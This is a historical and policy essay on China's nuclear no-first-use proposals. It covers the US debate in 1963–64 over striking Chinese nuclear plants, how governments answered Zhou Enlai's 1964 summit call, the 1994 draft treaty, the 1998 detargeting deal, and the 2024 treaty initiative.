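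The Kennedy administration therefore approached the Soviet government. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963 but made no progress. In July, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test ban talks, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev would not discuss it.

On 31 July 1963, the day China rejected the test ban and called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, a senior Pentagon official secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese nuclear plants with conventional bombs. The plan they finished in December required so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

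In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed sending commandos as another option. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, deep inside China, without being shot down. The two governments still set up a group to study raids, and the CIA continued to examine sabotage into early 1964.

Robert Johnson's next study, finished in April 1964, considered four kinds of attack. American bombers would need too many flights to be sure of destroying everything. Taiwan could not carry out an air raid without American help that would be impossible to hide. The United States had no agents inside China who could attack on the ground. The fourth option was a team of about 100 saboteurs dropped from the air, who could do great damage but not completely destroy a plant. Even a successful attack would delay China by only four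 or five years. By then China would probably have rebuilt underground, and in the meantime it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found all the targets. American intelligence was less accurate than he realized. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium from a reactor that they thought was at Baotou. Baotou had no such reactor, and the bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Johnson himself described as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

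The White House remained divided. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson quote the note as "I'm for it" and think it unclear whether Bundy was endorsing an attack or only more analysis.

On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone met for lunch and agreed that letting China test would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. President Johnson approved their decision that afternoon. The election was seven weeks away and he was running as the candidate of peace, but Burr and Richelson hesitate to call that the deciding reason.

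The argument went on regardless. Two days later Henry Rowen, the Pentagon official who thought India was a year from a bomb, told a planning lunch that the United States could destroy the two key plants in a limited conventional raid. He thought this would delay China by two to five years. He said the danger over fifteen years was enormous, pointing to how far the Soviet Union had come since its first test in 1949. Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been, and that Washington could hardly repeat the raid every few years.

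Robert Komer, a White House aide, described the lunch in a memo that the U.S. State Department later published. He suspected that several of those present had left believing that secret planning was under way. He added that if such planning was under way, or ought to be, the best cover might be to "put out the word that we've taken a negative decision". The decision of 15 September may therefore have been less final than it looks.

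The Soviet response did more to settle the matter. When Bundy approached Dobrynin again on 25 September, Dobrynin took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for the United States or the Soviet Union. China tested its bomb three weeks later.

Beijing could not have read these papers, but it had other warnings. Kennedy had told a press conference on 1 August 1963 that he would like to take "some steps now" to reduce the prospect of a nuclear China. That autumn the well-connected columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China "by whatever means". Taiwanese pilots were also flying American U-2 spy planes over China's nuclear plants. The Chinese government therefore had good reason to look harmless, and a promise of no first use would have made an attack on it harder to justify.

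That makes the explanation plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Neither the statement nor Zhou's remarks to Jay mention a strike on the nuclear plants. The proposed first step would not have prevented one, because it covered only nuclear weapons and the Americans were mostly considering conventional bombs and commandos. Withdrawing American forces from foreign bases would have made such a raid harder, but Beijing had just dropped that measure.

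The pledge cannot have caused the American decision not to attack China's nuclear plants either, since that decision came a month earlier. It may have helped discourage an attack afterwards. A presidential panel on the spread of nuclear weapons considered attacking the plants that winter and did not recommend it. In 1965 Navy officials suggested sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. Burr and Richelson observe that the pledge bore out the State Department's forecast that China would be cautious, which would have strengthened the officials who opposed an attack. But those officials had made the forecast a year before the pledge, based on China's weakness and past conduct.

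## How other governments replied, 1964 to 1966

Zhou Enlai sent the summit proposal to the world's heads of government on 17 October 1964, in almost the same words as the previous day's statement. China's news agency announced the message on 20 October, according to The Press's *APPEAL BY CHINA* (1964). Zhou wrote even to governments that did not recognise Beijing, including New Zealand and Japan.

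A 1964 press report from Tokyo, which Dawn (2014) reprinted, described the letter differently. It said the nuclear powers and countries close to having the bomb would first agree among themselves not to use nuclear weapons, and would then deal with everyone else. That would have given the nuclear powers a meeting of their own, which Zhou argued against two weeks later when he spoke to Douglas Jay. *Reply from Acting President, Dr. Subandrio, to Premier Zhou Enlai* (Subandrio, 1964), by Indonesia's foreign minister, quotes the letter at length. In the quoted text, a single summit of all countries is asked to reach the non-use agreement as its first step. The Tokyo reporter probably garbled the letter, since a direct quotation is better evidence than a newspaper summary.

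### The American response

President Johnson responded to the test on the afternoon of 16 October, before Zhou's message went out. In *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (Johnson, 1964), he said that the explosion was no surprise and that its military significance "should not be overestimated". He added that the "free world" would keep far greater nuclear strength, and that a Chinese bomb would not stop the United States from helping Asian countries against Chinese aggression. He mentioned neither the no-first-use pledge nor the summit, though China's announcement of the test contained both. They were hard to reconcile with his promise to Asia, since a non-use agreement would have excluded nuclear weapons from the help he was offering.

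Johnson briefed congressional leaders three days later. Bundy's notes, published as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), cover the state of the Chinese programme, the danger that other countries would follow, and how to limit the psychological effect of the test. McNamara said the United States had 2,700 nuclear weapons on alert that could survive an attack, and that 800 of them would do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union. He also said American war plans already included targets in China. Bundy recorded no discussion of the Chinese proposal.

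The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the test ban instead. On 20 October the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, suggested to Rusk that they extend it to underground tests. Rusk said the United States needed adequate verification, Dobrynin repeated the usual Soviet position, and they made no progress. A complete ban then would have stopped China's testing after one explosion, when the United States already had the results of more than 300.

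Some of Johnson's aides wanted to talk to Beijing. James Thomson of the National Security Council staff wrote on 28 October that China would soon be part of international negotiations on nuclear weapons "one way or another". He advised the president to say after the election that he was willing to discuss arms control in a forum that included China. Robert Komer argued in November that the Chinese test was a reason for such talks. But neither memorandum discussed China's proposed summit or non-use agreement, and both were largely about tactics. Komer wanted a position that would put more of the blame for continued friction on Beijing.

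When Johnson's advisers discussed China's UN seat on 18 November, Rusk opposed any softening, saying that a concession would reward China and the Soviet Union for their hostile conduct and make war in the Pacific more likely. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, listed bringing China into disarmament talks among the alternatives to study. Johnson said he was inclined to listen to Rusk.

### What passed through Warsaw

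The United States and China could still talk through their ambassadors in Poland. These meetings had begun in Geneva in August 1955 and had produced nothing on disarmament, though China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that they quickly led to an agreement on letting civilians return home.

Later accounts hold that China used the Warsaw talks in late 1964 to offer the United States a joint declaration of no first use. The State Department's *Index* to its published papers on China shows that John Cabot and Wang Guoquan, the new Chinese ambassador, discussed nuclear matters at the last Warsaw meeting of that year. The volume runs in date order and prints the report of that meeting after a memorandum of 23 November, so the two men probably met in the last weeks of the year. The topic and timing fit such an offer, but the index entry does not confirm that China made it, how it was worded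 or how the United States answered.

If China did make the offer, it would count against the suspicion that China proposed only things nobody could accept, though the terms would still have favoured China. The United States could have agreed to a declaration between the two governments without holding a summit, involving the UN or recognising Beijing.

On 25 November 1965, American officials told reporters that the United States had asked China several times in Warsaw to begin disarmament talks, according to The Press' *ARMS TALKS* (1965). They said China had replied each time that the two governments must first settle the question of Taiwan.

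This is plausible, because Beijing put Taiwan first in most of its dealings with Washington. But the officials were unnamed and were describing secret talks at a time when it helped them to make China look obstructive. Thomson and Komer had recommended shifting the blame to Beijing a year before, and the UN General Assembly was about to vote on a disarmament conference that would include China. The officials also left out the draft on a nuclear-free zone that Wang Bingnan had handed to Cabot in August 1963, which shows that China had been willing to discuss nuclear weapons in Warsaw at least once, on its own terms.

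### Western allies and Asian neighbours

New Zealand's prime minister, Keith Holyoake, answered the proposal in much more detail than Johnson did. Papers Past's *Chinese Explosion Attacked* records three objections he made on 21 October. He said the proposal contained "not a word about effective inspection and control". He also said it ignored conventional forces, which would leave China freer to fight local wars with its large army. Finally, he said it broke what he called a basic principle of all disarmament talks, that no stage should give either side a significant military advantage.

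The first two objections were fair, and Beijing had not answered the first since Cabot raised it in 1963. The third is more debatable. A rule that no stage may change the military balance keeps the leader ahead until the last weapon is gone, even though it sounds neutral. A latecomer that accepts the rule has to trust the leader to carry out the final stage.

Holyoake also mocked China for offering to destroy its few bombs if the United States dismantled its defence position around the world, although the 1964 proposal no longer asked for foreign bases to be closed.

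The British government put off its answer. On 26 November, nearly six weeks after Zhou sent his message, the new prime minister, Harold Wilson, told the House of Commons that he was considering a reply and that the matter should wait for his talks in Washington (Hansard, 1964). Wilson thought that disarmament might start without China but could not go far without it. In June 1965 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that Zhou's message had stated the Chinese position on disarmament clearly (Hansard, 1965). The government evidently took the message seriously as a statement of policy, whatever it thought of the proposal.

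Japan and India had more at stake, because both were within reach of any future Chinese nuclear force. Japan also relied on the American guarantee, which a non-use agreement would have ended. Early in October, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, had asked a summit of non-aligned countries in Cairo to send a mission to dissuade Beijing from testing a bomb, but the other leaders did not take up the idea. The Chinese proposal offered India a promise that it would not suffer nuclear attack, but did nothing about the Chinese army that had defeated India in 1962. It would also have bound India if India came close to having a bomb.

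### The favourable replies

Some governments supported Zhou. Claude Chayet, a French diplomat in Beijing, counted fourteen replies by 10 December and six more in the following days (*Telegram number 1508-10 from Claude Chayet*, 1964). The last six came from Yugoslavia, Pakistan, Kuwait, Yemen, Burma and Romania. That made twenty replies in two months, when there were well over a hundred governments in the world. Chayet judged the replies from North Korea, Albania, North Vietnam and Romania, all communist states, to be the most strongly supportive.

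The Soviet Union had dismissed China's call for a summit as propaganda in August 1963. On 7 December 1964 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spoke favourably of the new proposal at the UN General Assembly. The proposal had changed somewhat since 1963, but the bigger change was in Moscow, where the leadership had removed Khrushchev two days before the Chinese test. His successors had an interest in calming the quarrel with Beijing, and endorsing the proposal committed them to little as long as the Western powers rejected it. Dobrynin's suggestion to Rusk in October is a better guide to what Moscow wanted from Washington.

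Romania's premier signed his reply four days after Gromyko's speech, and Chayet thought the Romanians might have waited to hear the Soviet view. Beijing published the reply within four days instead of the usual ten to fifteen, which Chayet found remarkable. Beijing evidently wanted to publicize support from inside the Soviet bloc.

The Indonesian reply is more revealing because papers survive from both sides. President Sukarno congratulated the Chinese ambassador on the test and fully supported the summit. Subandrio was more practical, first suggesting that the Geneva disarmament conference invite China and several other Asian and African countries. In his formal reply of 30 October, written as acting president, he called the summit "quite agreeable" but said that the five nuclear powers should meet first. He very much doubted that the summit would ever take place otherwise.

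### Why China refused to go to Geneva

Subandrio was referring to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, a conference that had met in Geneva since 1962. An official history of the American arms control agency, released by the State Department, lists the committee's members as five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight non-aligned countries. France had one of the NATO seats but never took it, because President Charles de Gaulle regarded the conference as a propaganda exercise.

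The Chinese Foreign Ministry sent its ambassador in Jakarta a set of answers on 27 October. *Cable from the Chinese Foreign Ministry* (1964, Wilson Center Digital Archive) gives two main reasons for staying away from the conference. The first was that the UN had organised it, and China would "never participate in any conference related to the United Nations" until it recovered its seat. The second was that a few big powers manipulated the conference to protect their nuclear monopoly, and adding a couple of Asian or African countries would not change that. The ministry added that the conference had achieved nothing in two years.

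The first reason was partly mistaken. The United States and the Soviet Union had set up the conference by agreement in 1961, and the General Assembly had only endorsed it. But this origin supports the second reason, because China would have entered a body that the two leading nuclear powers had designed, with seats for their alliances and for countries that belonged to neither.

Zhou expressed the same resentment to Jay a week later. He said nobody had invited China to disarmament conferences before it had a bomb, but now people wanted it there because it had joined the "nuclear club". He complained that the three treaty powers had presented the test ban to everyone else as an accomplished fact, which he called "power politics, not international equality". Zhou was giving a visiting minister the official line, but the ministry had written much the same to its own ambassador.

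The cable also shows how little patience Beijing had with compromise, even when the proposal came from a friendly government that had just praised the Chinese bomb. The ministry told the ambassador to thank Subandrio for a suggestion made "with good will". Privately, it told the ambassador that Subandrio was working with "the imperialists and the revisionists" and might be looking for a way to open negotiations with Washington and Moscow. The ambassador was to "resolutely destroy his trickery" and ask the leader of Indonesia's Communist Party for advice.

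China's absence from the UN is only part of the explanation, because others had proposed a meeting separate from Geneva. U Thant, the UN secretary-general, suggested talks among the five nuclear powers that autumn. De Gaulle had already proposed direct negotiations among the five, but the others had turned him down. Such a meeting could have taken place outside the UN, with China as a full member beside the United States. It should have appealed to Beijing if equal standing with the leading powers was all it wanted, yet Zhou rejected small meetings when Jay raised the idea.

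He had a reason beyond pride to insist on a summit of all countries. The other four nuclear powers had some interest in limiting the Chinese programme while it was still small, and China would have faced them alone at a meeting of five. China was asking for more than equality, because it would have had the majority on its side at the larger summit.

The refusals therefore do not show that the proposal was empty. Beijing's reasons were consistent, and it really was excluded from the UN. But Beijing turned down every smaller meeting that might have led to the summit, and Subandrio was surely right that the summit would not happen without one. A government that urgently wanted an agreement on the use of nuclear weapons would probably have tried one of these meetings, if only to embarrass the other governments when they refused.

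### The world conference of 1965

The UN soon offered something much closer to what Zhou had asked for. In October 1964 the non-aligned leaders at Cairo had called for a world disarmament conference, and the UN Disarmament Commission took up the idea the following June. The General Assembly endorsed it on 29 November 1965 by 112 votes to none, with one abstention. Its resolution called for all countries to be invited to a conference no later than 1967, and for a widely representative committee to prepare it.

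China could have attended the proposed disarmament conference without first winning Taipei's seat in the UN General Assembly, and most participants would have had no nuclear weapons. Unlike Zhou's plan, however, the resolution covered disarmament in general and did not make a ban on using nuclear weapons the first step. The proposal had also come through a UN vote, and Beijing, which had said it would attend no conference connected with the UN, would not take part. The preparations failed, and no conference was held in 1967.

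This refusal is harder to defend than China's refusal of the Geneva talks. The Assembly had met Zhou's main condition, that every country should be able to attend, and China could have asked to put non-use at the top of the agenda. Beijing may have feared that any dealings with a UN project would weaken its claim to the Chinese seat. If so, it put that claim ahead of the summit it had been demanding since 1963.

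Beijing never formally withdrew the summit proposal, so it has no exact end date. China and the United States were still discussing disarmament in Warsaw in 1966, and the State Department index lists Zhou's views on it under that year. By then China was entering the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his opponents in the party, and carrying out more nuclear tests. The proposal had lapsed in practice by the end of 1967 at the latest, but the no-first-use pledge, which needed no other government's agreement, remained in force.

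### Whether the proposal reduced China's isolation

China got no summit and no agreement on the use of nuclear weapons. It may have gained sympathy, especially in Asia and Africa. The Foreign Ministry claimed in its cable of 27 October, only ten days after Zhou sent his message, that "quite a few" countries there had responded with enthusiasm. North Korea's written reply, according to Chayet, was dated two days after the cable, and Indonesia's a day after that. Some governments had no doubt answered in conversation, as Sukarno had, but the ministry was also trying to persuade Indonesia that others already supported China.

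Better evidence of China's standing comes from governments that opposed China. In November 1964 the Canadians told Rusk that the General Assembly would probably vote 53 to 45, with 15 abstentions, to give Beijing the Chinese seat. Stevenson thought the United States still had a slight majority but would lose it within a year. American officials blamed several things, including French recognition of Beijing, wavering African governments and China's nuclear test. Rusk complained to the Canadian ambassador that some people now treated the test as a reason for admitting China to the UN.

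None of these officials mentioned the summit proposal as a cause. Harlan Cleveland, who ran UN affairs at the State Department, listed the events that might persuade Chinese leaders that toughness worked. He included French recognition, Western trade credits, Khrushchev's fall and the political effects of the test, but nothing about disarmament. Rusk also said that, as far as he knew, no Western government with an embassy in Beijing had criticised China's conduct directly to the Chinese government in two years, a silence that the four-week-old proposal could not explain.

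The UN General Assembly split 47 to 47 in November 1965 on whether to give China's seat to Beijing. Beijing's disarmament proposal may have made it easier for some governments to support a country that had just tested a bomb, but that support had begun to grow earlier and had stronger causes.

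## The draft no-first-use treaty of 1994

In the 1960s China stopped pressing for a world summit, but it kept asking for a promise about the use of nuclear weapons. Over the next thirty years it narrowed the promise and asked fewer governments to make it. In January 1994 it gave a draft no-first-use treaty to the four other nuclear-weapon states.

Pan, a retired Chinese general who is sympathetic to the policy, writes in *On China's No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2002) that after its first nuclear test China proposed that it and the United States agree never to use nuclear weapons against each other. By June 1966 it had reduced the proposal to no first use, to make it easier for the United States to accept. In 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a conference of the five nuclear powers, and China refused. That November, newly seated at the United Nations, China told the General Assembly that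 the nuclear powers should begin by promising not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and not to use them at all against countries without them. In June 1982, at a UN special session on disarmament, it presented a longer plan, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and cut their arsenals, before the smaller nuclear powers did the same. All five would agree not to use nuclear weapons at all, and until they reached that agreement, each would promise not to use them first.

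China's changed position helps explain why it eventually approached only four governments. In 1964 it was outside the UN and had turned down every meeting smaller than a summit of all countries. By 1994 it held a veto in the Security Council and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in March 1992, as one of the five nuclear-weapon states, so a meeting of those five no longer threatened its standing. A treaty about first use also mainly concerns governments that have nuclear weapons, and China now had a separate request on behalf of all other countries.

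### The text and its timing

According to a Chinese government fact sheet (2004), the draft was titled "Treaty on Mutual No-First-Use of Nuclear Weapons", and China asked the five nuclear-weapon states to begin consultations as soon as possible. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official writing for the Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Honolulu, reports that China did not make the draft public, so its articles, its duration and any provision for checking compliance are not on the public record. China did not publish the elements of such a treaty until 2024.

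The 1994 draft probably covered only first use by nuclear powers against one another. The Chinese government's *China's National Statement on Security Assurances* (1995) lists no first use and the promise to countries without nuclear weapons as separate undertakings. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Disarmament* (2009) calls for a treaty on no first use "against one another" and a second agreement to protect non-nuclear countries. A treaty limited in this way would have barred the United States from using nuclear weapons first against Russia or China, but not against North Korea or Iraq.

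Under any wording of the treaty, inspectors could have looked only for preparations that make sense for a government planning to strike first. Alberque argues that a pledge has meaning only if it shows in a country's nuclear posture, deployments and exercises. Checking these would have required the parties to reveal a good deal about their forces, and China did not disclose even how many warheads it had.

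Alberque thinks China produced the draft to distract attention from its nuclear testing. China was still testing after the other four had stopped, and negotiations on a complete test ban were about to open in Geneva. *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* (Niu 2025) links the draft to Russia instead. The Soviet Union had pledged no first use in June 1982, and Russia withdrew the pledge in November 1993, two months before China circulated its draft. On this reading, China wanted the other nuclear powers to pledge no first use after Russia had just dropped its own pledge.

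Each explanation has some support. China did use the proposal to defend its testing. Its statement on the nuclear test of 17 August 1995 also called for immediate negotiations on no first use. But a government that mainly wanted to impress the public would normally have published the draft. Niu infers his explanation from the dates and acknowledges that no public Chinese criticism of the Russian decision can be found. His explanation fits better with what China did next, which was to get Russia to renew the promise toward China. Neither explanation accounts for the substance of the proposal, because China had been asking for much the same thing since the 1960s.

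### How the four replied

None of the four accepted the treaty, and in 2009 China was still asking them to negotiate one.

American officials were the most explicit. Sandy Berger, President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, told reporters in June 1998 that the United States was unwilling to change its doctrine on first use. He called this "a bottom red line for us" (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry and National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998). He gave no reason, but the doctrine was part of the American guarantee to allies, and a promise to China would have raised questions about that guarantee elsewhere.

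Russia had just withdrawn its general no-first-use pledge and would not renew it. In September 1994 it made a bilateral no-first-use promise to China, which allowed Russia to keep the option of first use against NATO.

Britain and France seem never to have replied in public. Both belonged to NATO, which kept the option of first use, and both had small arsenals that they regarded as a last resort. In December 1998, Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, argued at a NATO meeting for giving up first use. According to Pan (who dates the meeting a year later than the article he cites), the United States openly opposed the idea and Fischer could not persuade the alliance. Germany was the country that the threat of first use had been meant to protect for forty years, so at least one ally had come to value the threat less.

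### Who pays for no first use

Under the draft treaty, all five governments would have made the same promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. How much each gave up would have depended on whether it could imagine a war that it or an ally might lose without those weapons.

For most of the Cold War, NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first because it expected to be outnumbered in troops and tanks if the Soviet Union and its allies attacked West Germany. Without that threat, it would have had to pay for much larger armies or accept a greater risk of defeat. In 1982 four former American officials proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that NATO reconsider this policy. They included McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, who in 1964 had discussed an attack on China's nuclear plants. Their article started a debate that lasted for years, but NATO did not promise to forgo first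 use.

In Asia the United States faced fewer tanks but greater distances. It had promised to defend Japan and South Korea from across an ocean, and it might have to intervene in a war over Taiwan. By threatening first use, it warned potential attackers that a quick local victory might not end the war, and assured its allies that they did not need nuclear weapons of their own. If Japan had lost confidence in the guarantee and built a bomb, China would have been worse off too. Pan mentions a nuclear-armed Japan among the possibilities that trouble Chinese planners.

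China had no such allies to protect, and NTI describes China's existing pledge as partly a product of necessity, because its arsenal was small. China was offering to give up first use, which it could hardly have carried out and said it did not want.

| | What it would have given up | What it would have gained, if everyone kept the promise |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The threat to answer a Russian or Chinese conventional attack on an ally with nuclear weapons | A Russian promise not to turn to nuclear weapons in a war it was losing, and a binding version of China's pledge |
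| Russia | The option it had taken back in November 1993 | An end to NATO's threat of first use |
| Britain and France | First use as a last resort | The same promise from Russia |
| China | The freedom to withdraw a pledge it had already made | An end to the American threat of first use, especially in a war over Taiwan |
| American allies, who would not have signed | Part of the American guarantee | A lower risk of nuclear war on their own territory |

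By this measure, the treaty was an equalizing proposal. It was much milder than the 1964 non-use agreement, because every party would have kept its weapons and its right to retaliate.

The table simplifies in two ways. First, it doesn't show that the balance in Europe had changed by 1994. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia now had the weaker army, which is the most likely reason it withdrew the Soviet pledge. The old argument for NATO's threat of first use had lost much of its force. The United States would therefore have given up less in Europe than in 1964 or 1982, while Russia would have given up more.

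The other concerns China. In a war between the United States and China alone, the United States had much stronger conventional forces, as Niu points out. By the reasoning that applied to NATO, China might have wanted to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States would have benefited from holding it to its pledge. In the scenario Pan describes, American conventional weapons might destroy China's missiles in their silos, and the pledge would forbid a nuclear reply. Sha Zukang, who represented China in the disarmament talks in Geneva in the 1990s, later urged his government to review the pledge because of growing pressure from the United States and its alliances, according to Laura Zhou of the *South China Morning Post*. A treaty would have made that review more awkward, so China was offering to give up something in 1994, though not much.

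The military balance with China does not by itself explain the American refusal. If the United States had promised China that it would never use nuclear weapons first, it would have found it hard to persuade South Korea, Japan or Poland that it might. The treaty also covered Russia, so it would have bound the United States in Europe too.

### The case that everyone gains

Supporters reply that this accounting leaves out the treaty's main benefit, which is to reduce the pressure to fire first in a crisis. Each of two opposing nuclear powers has to consider that the other may try to destroy its weapons on the ground. That gives it a reason to fire early, or as soon as its radars indicate an attack, even though the warning may be false. Each side knows the other is thinking the same way, which makes both more nervous. If both were confident that neither would strike first, they could wait. The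 largest powers would gain as much from this as the smallest, because they too could be destroyed in a war that starts by mistake.

Dai Huaicheng, who heads the secretariat of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, argues in *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals*, published in 2024 by the IISS, a London research institute, that if all five states adopted no first use, Russia and the United States might stop keeping missiles ready to launch on warning. He also says that nuclear war among the five would then never break out. That is true only if every government keeps its pledge, and a government that was losing a war might break it.

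On arms spending, Pan also argues that governments planning only to retaliate would need fewer and less advanced weapons, so deep cuts would become possible. This is plausible because retaliating against cities takes far fewer warheads than destroying an opponent's missiles, which also requires accuracy.

But these benefits depend on changes to the forces themselves, which a promise does not bring about. Pan concedes that after its 1982 pledge, the Soviet Union continued to improve the weapons it would have needed for a first strike, and other governments doubted its sincerity. Adam Mount (2024), of the Federation of American Scientists, thinks declarations of no first use are unlikely to make much difference in a nuclear crisis between the United States and China, but that the idea can reduce risk if the two countries take practical steps in their planning.

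A ban on first use would also have failed to address one of the likelier ways for a nuclear war to begin. Niu describes a scenario in which American conventional strikes accidentally hit Chinese nuclear forces, because China keeps some of its conventional and nuclear systems close together. Chinese leaders might take this for an attempt to disarm them and feel that they had to use their remaining missiles or lose them. The United States would have kept its promise, since it had used only conventional weapons, but China would have been under strong pressure to break its own.

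The shared benefit was therefore real but uncertain, and it depended on later changes in how each country armed itself. The disadvantage to the United States was more immediate. A threat of first use depends largely on what other governments believe, so a public promise would have weakened it on the day of signature. A government could reasonably refuse such a treaty even if it had no plan to start a nuclear war. China had the least to lose from the treaty, which helps explain why it kept proposing it.

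### What China obtained from Russia

The presidents of China and Russia signed a joint statement on 3 September 1994. Each country promised not to use nuclear weapons first against the other and not to aim its strategic nuclear weapons at it. They repeated both promises in a declaration of April 1996, which the United Nations circulated. (Pan dates the original statement a day later.)

This was a partial success for China. Russia had dropped its general no-first-use pledge ten months earlier, and now it renewed the pledge toward China alone. Promising not to use nuclear weapons first against a neighbour with a very large army was a real concession for Russia, whose own army was in decline. Moscow presumably thought war with China was unlikely and valued good relations more than the option of first use. Unlike the United States, it also had no partners like Japan, South Korea or Taiwan that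 might have seen the promise as abandonment.

China had less success in the test ban negotiations. In June 1994 it submitted *Proposed wording for the CTBT article on "Security assurances for States parties"* (1994), an attempt to put promises about nuclear weapons into the test ban treaty. The final treaty had no such article. On 29 July 1996, when the Chinese government announced that it would stop testing, it again asked all nuclear-weapon states to pledge no first use and those with the largest arsenals to make drastic cuts. It did not make these requests conditions. It stopped testing the next day and signed the treaty in September, though neither request had been met.

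### Detargeting, and why it was easy to grant

The United States did offer China a smaller step, detargeting, which means removing an opponent's coordinates from a missile's guidance system. In January 1994, the same month as the Chinese draft, the American and Russian presidents had announced that they would detarget their strategic missiles by 30 May. According to the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries.

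The United States proposed the same detargeting arrangement to China in 1996, but the two governments disagreed about whether it was worth having without a no-first-use pledge. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Christopher in China for arms control discussions* (1996) quotes both sides. Winston Lord, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said an agreement would "probably be primarily symbolic" but useful. He said the Chinese wanted to link it with no first use, "which we cannot agree to". China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said his government accepted detargeting but wanted to add no first use so that the agreement would "have real content". The disagreement remained unresolved for a year and a half.

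China gave way on 27 June 1998, when Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced a detargeting agreement in Beijing without any promise on first use. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that Clinton, asked whether he had made a concession to get the agreement, said that the American position on no first use had not changed and that he was not prepared to change it. Jiang told the same press conference that the agreement showed the two countries to be "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. He may have accepted it because it showed this. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the month before, and both presidents wanted a successful summit.

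The agreement had little substance. It covered strategic nuclear weapons under the two countries' "respective control". The White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998) records a reporter asking whether that phrase included weapons on NATO bases in Europe. Berger said it meant all missiles under American control and that he would rather not be more specific. When another reporter asked again, he offered to talk about it later. On 7 July, ten days after the announcement, a Pentagon briefer said he understood that nobody had yet worked out any details. He added that American forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*.

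The United States was therefore promising China that it would keep doing what it already did. It gave up no missiles and did not change its guarantee to its allies. China could not check whether the target coordinates had been removed, and critics pointed out that crews could restore them in minutes. Clinton exaggerated when he said the agreement would completely eliminate the prospect of an accidental launch. A missile without a target can still launch by accident, although it is less likely to hit a city.

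A promise of no first use is as easy to break as a promise not to aim missiles at another state, but it has a greater effect on deterrence in peacetime. Allies and enemies cannot see the settings in a guidance computer, so changing them does not weaken deterrence. A declared readiness to use nuclear weapons first works only because others know about it, so publicly renouncing it immediately removes most of its value. In January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states jointly said that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has noted, but they had still not agreed on no first use.

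## The no-first-use proposal from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 China again asked the other nuclear-weapon states for a treaty against first use, and this time it published the main terms in a two-page working paper, *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), dated 12 July. China submitted the paper in Geneva to a meeting preparing for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years to judge how well the treaty is working.

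That spring, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a senator that she knew of a specific Chinese no-first-use proposal and that several American agencies would have to consider it, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*.

### The terms

The Chinese government argued that nobody can win a nuclear war, and that promises of no first use would build trust among the nuclear powers and help prevent an arms race. It called such promises a practical step towards carrying out Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. It also said that no first use was becoming "an important consensus", and cited support from the UN secretary-general, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union and the New Agenda Coalition, a group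 of countries that promotes disarmament. None of these supporters has nuclear weapons, so they would give up nothing under such a pledge.

In the text it published on 23 July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that on 16 October 1964 China had promised both no first use and, unconditionally, never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. The 1964 statement contained only the first promise, though that promise implied the second. The second appeared as part of an agreement that China wanted all the nuclear powers to make.

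China proposed four elements for the treaty:

- a preamble, in which the parties would say that nuclear war must never be fought and would repeat their commitment to the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of all weapons of mass destruction;
- a promise by each party not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances", and to support the early conclusion of a separate treaty protecting non-nuclear countries and nuclear-weapon-free zones;
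- a right to withdraw if a party decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests;
- unlimited duration, with no reservations, meaning that no government could attach exceptions of its own when it joined.

The treaty's main promise would protect only the states that join it. A member could comply and still use nuclear weapons first against India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, whereas China's own pledge covers every country, including India. The second half of the promise would not protect these four either, because it covers countries without nuclear weapons.

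Without the ban on reservations, the United States might have signed the treaty but exempted the defence of Japan and South Korea, much as governments kept a right to retaliate when they joined the 1925 ban on poison gas.

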